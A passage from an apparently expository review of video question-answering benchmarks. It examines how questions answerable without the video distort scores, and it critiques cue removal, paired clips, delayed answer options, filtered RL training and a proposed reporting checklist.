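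*NARU* (2026), a benchmark of very long Japanese videos, automates the process. One agent tries to answer each question without the video. If it succeeds, a second agent looks for the cue, such as the correct answer being the only polite option, and proposes a revision. This is cheaper than expert review, but the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the questions, tries to answer them without the video and identifies the cues, so it can't be expected to find cues that only another model would use.

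Repeated rewriting also gives a bad question several chances to pass. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question blind, and five revisions leave the cue in place. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 67% chance of missing at least one of the five versions, which the process would then accept. A final blind test with several attempts per question, using a model that was not used in the rewriting, would help catch these questions.

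### Using two clips with different answers

Asking the same question about two clips that require different answers is the strongest protection against textual cues. Without frames, Qwen3-VL-32B scored exactly 50% on DementiaCare-Bench's paired questions about whether a caregiver responded appropriately.

That result shows that the design works, but Sheikholeslami and colleagues also conclude from it that the model "cannot recognise whether the caregiver in front of it" followed the recommended practice. The 50% doesn't support that conclusion, because it comes from a run without frames. Only the score with the video can show whether the model recognises good care.

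Suitable pairs are hard to find. Only 38 of the 56 source videos could be paired, and a paired question must be about something that differs between the clips. Pairing also doesn't ensure that a question needs motion, since a single frame may be enough to tell the clips apart.

### Hiding the options until the end

Piercy and colleagues change when the model sees the options. Their method, Option-Delayed Replay, is for agents that search a video in several steps:

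1. The agent gets the question without the options, searches the video, and finishes with a free answer.
2. The researchers restore the saved record of that search, either halfway through or at the last step.
3. They add the options. From halfway, the agent can continue searching. At the last step, it can only choose.

When the options were revealed only at the last step, scores stayed close to those from ordinary multiple choice. Revealing them last keeps them from guiding the search, but the agent can still use them to choose an answer. An agent that never found the moment when someone pours the cooking oil could still pick the wok, because few people would pour oil into the sink or onto the floor. Piercy and colleagues acknowledge that the last step keeps whatever advantage the options give without the video. Giving the agent the same final choice with an empty search record could measure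 that advantage.

Free answers avoid this problem but make scoring less certain. Piercy and colleagues had language models rate each free answer from 0 to 100. Multiple-choice scores were on average 13.0 to 42.2 points higher than free-answer scores, depending on the rating required to count a free answer as correct.

### Does removing text-answerable questions improve training?

Questions that a model can answer from text may also be poor training material, because training on them rewards the model for ignoring the video. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong without visual input, which make up 69.1% of the full training set. More than half of the full set is about still images. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and is trained to favor those that score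 better than the others.

The table gives average accuracy on Video-MME, Video-MMMU and MMVU:

| Frames per video | Before training (%) | Full set (%) | Filtered set (%) | Filtered minus full (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6 | 52.0 | 56.8 | +4.8 |
| 32 | 56.1 | 53.9 | 58.5 | +4.6 |
| 64 | 57.2 | 53.3 | 59.5 | +6.2 |

The 6.2-point gain is measured against the model trained on the full set, which scored lower than it had before training. Training on the filtered set added only 2.3 points to the original model's score at 64 frames. The 6.2-point average also depends heavily on MMVU, where the filtered set's advantage over the full set at 64 frames was 12.4 points, compared with 4.0 on Video-MMMU and 2.2 on Video-MME.

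The two training runs may have differed in more than their data. Zhang and colleagues identify the full-set model as Video-R1, an earlier system whose data, they say, included a separate set for supervised training before reinforcement learning. On MMVU with 16 frames, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.5%, a version with only supervised training scored 51.3%, and Video-R1 scored 54.5%. Video-R1's lower score than the original model could therefore come from the supervised stage rather than from text-answerable questions in the reinforcement stage.

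#### Grounding or difficulty?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the questions left after filtering teach the model to use visual evidence. But the filter also removes easy questions, and in this kind of training the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers to it are equally good. Harder questions could therefore make training more efficient whether or not answering them requires the video.

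On items that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer from text, filtered training beat full-set training by 3.5, 4.5 and 5.0 points at the three frame counts, slightly less than on the benchmarks as a whole. If filtered training had mainly improved the use of visual evidence, the gain should have been largest on those items. Extra frames don't help distinguish the explanations either, because going from 16 to 64 frames raised accuracy by 2.7 points after filtered training and by 2.6 points before any training.

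A stricter filter did worse. With 32 frames, a set of about 161,000 questions chosen with three models gave 58.9%, while the stricter filter's smaller set of about 148,000 gave 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller set had lost useful variety. It isn't clear what made the filter stricter, because it counted a question as answerable without the video only if Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right in four option orders instead of two, which should have removed fewer questions.

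To separate the effect of grounding from that of difficulty, researchers would need to train in the same way on three sets of equal size: the filtered questions, a random sample, and text-answerable questions that the model finds just as hard when it has the video. If training on the filtered questions gave better results than training on the random sample but not the third set, difficulty would be the better explanation.

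### Training with mismatched clips

Sheikholeslami and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-VL-32B to check the video by training it on 1,940 examples from DementiaCare-Bench. Half of the examples paired a question with frames from its own clip. The other half used frames from an unrelated clip, and the correct response was that the visual evidence was insufficient, so a model that answered from the text alone would get these wrong.

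Sheikholeslami and colleagues measure "video dependence" as the model's best accuracy with frames minus its accuracy without them. On the 297 held-out questions, it rose from −3.3 points before training to +4.5 afterwards. About seven-eighths of that change came from the LLM-Answerable items, where frames lowered accuracy by 9.9 points before training and by 1.7 afterwards. On Temporal items, the benefit of frames grew from 17.4 to 23.6 points, but there are only about 40 such items, so the change amounts to two or three answers. The benefit hardly changed on Semantic items. The researchers therefore interpret the result as less overconfidence, not as proof that the model had learned to follow events.

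Even that interpretation goes beyond the evidence. Accuracy without frames also rose, from 83.6% to 88.6%, so the model had learned something about the benchmark's wording or subject that didn't depend on the clips. All the held-out questions also came with their own clips, so the test didn't measure whether the model had learned to decline when the clip was wrong. Testing it on mismatched clips would measure this, and training a second copy on matched examples alone would show how much the mismatched ones contributed.

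### A reporting checklist

Piercy and colleagues recommend that every video benchmark report blind scores and simple word-rule baselines, use a scorer that accepts answers in any clear format, delay showing agents the answer options, and have people check the answer key. This list should be longer, given the errors described so far.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The chance level, averaged over the items' option counts | Mistaking lucky guesses for textual cues |
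| Blind and sighted scores from the same model, with the same items and scorer | Mistaking a difference between models or scorers for the effect of the video |
| What replaced the video, and whether sound or subtitles remained | Crediting the question text with an answer that came from elsewhere |
| Each item's raw output in both conditions | Overlooking answers that the video made wrong, and scoring errors that others could correct |
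| The full sorting rule, with model versions, dates and number of attempts | Treating one model's result as a permanent property of the item |
| The score and number of items for every group, including unsolved items | Attributing a lead on text-answerable items to better vision, or reading too much into a few dozen items |
| Results after deleting the same number of items at random | Crediting a filter with something that any smaller test would show |
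| The mix of topics and difficulty before and after filtering | Mistaking a change in the questions for a change in ability |
| Which tested models also wrote, filtered or checked the items | Ranking a model on a test that its own answers helped to shape |
| Confidence intervals that keep questions about the same clip together | Treating a chance difference as a real one |
| Human scores with and without the video, and the share of keys that people checked | Mistaking faulty items for difficult ones |
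| For free answers, the judge and the rating that counts as correct | Mistaking a strict or lenient judge for a better or worse model |
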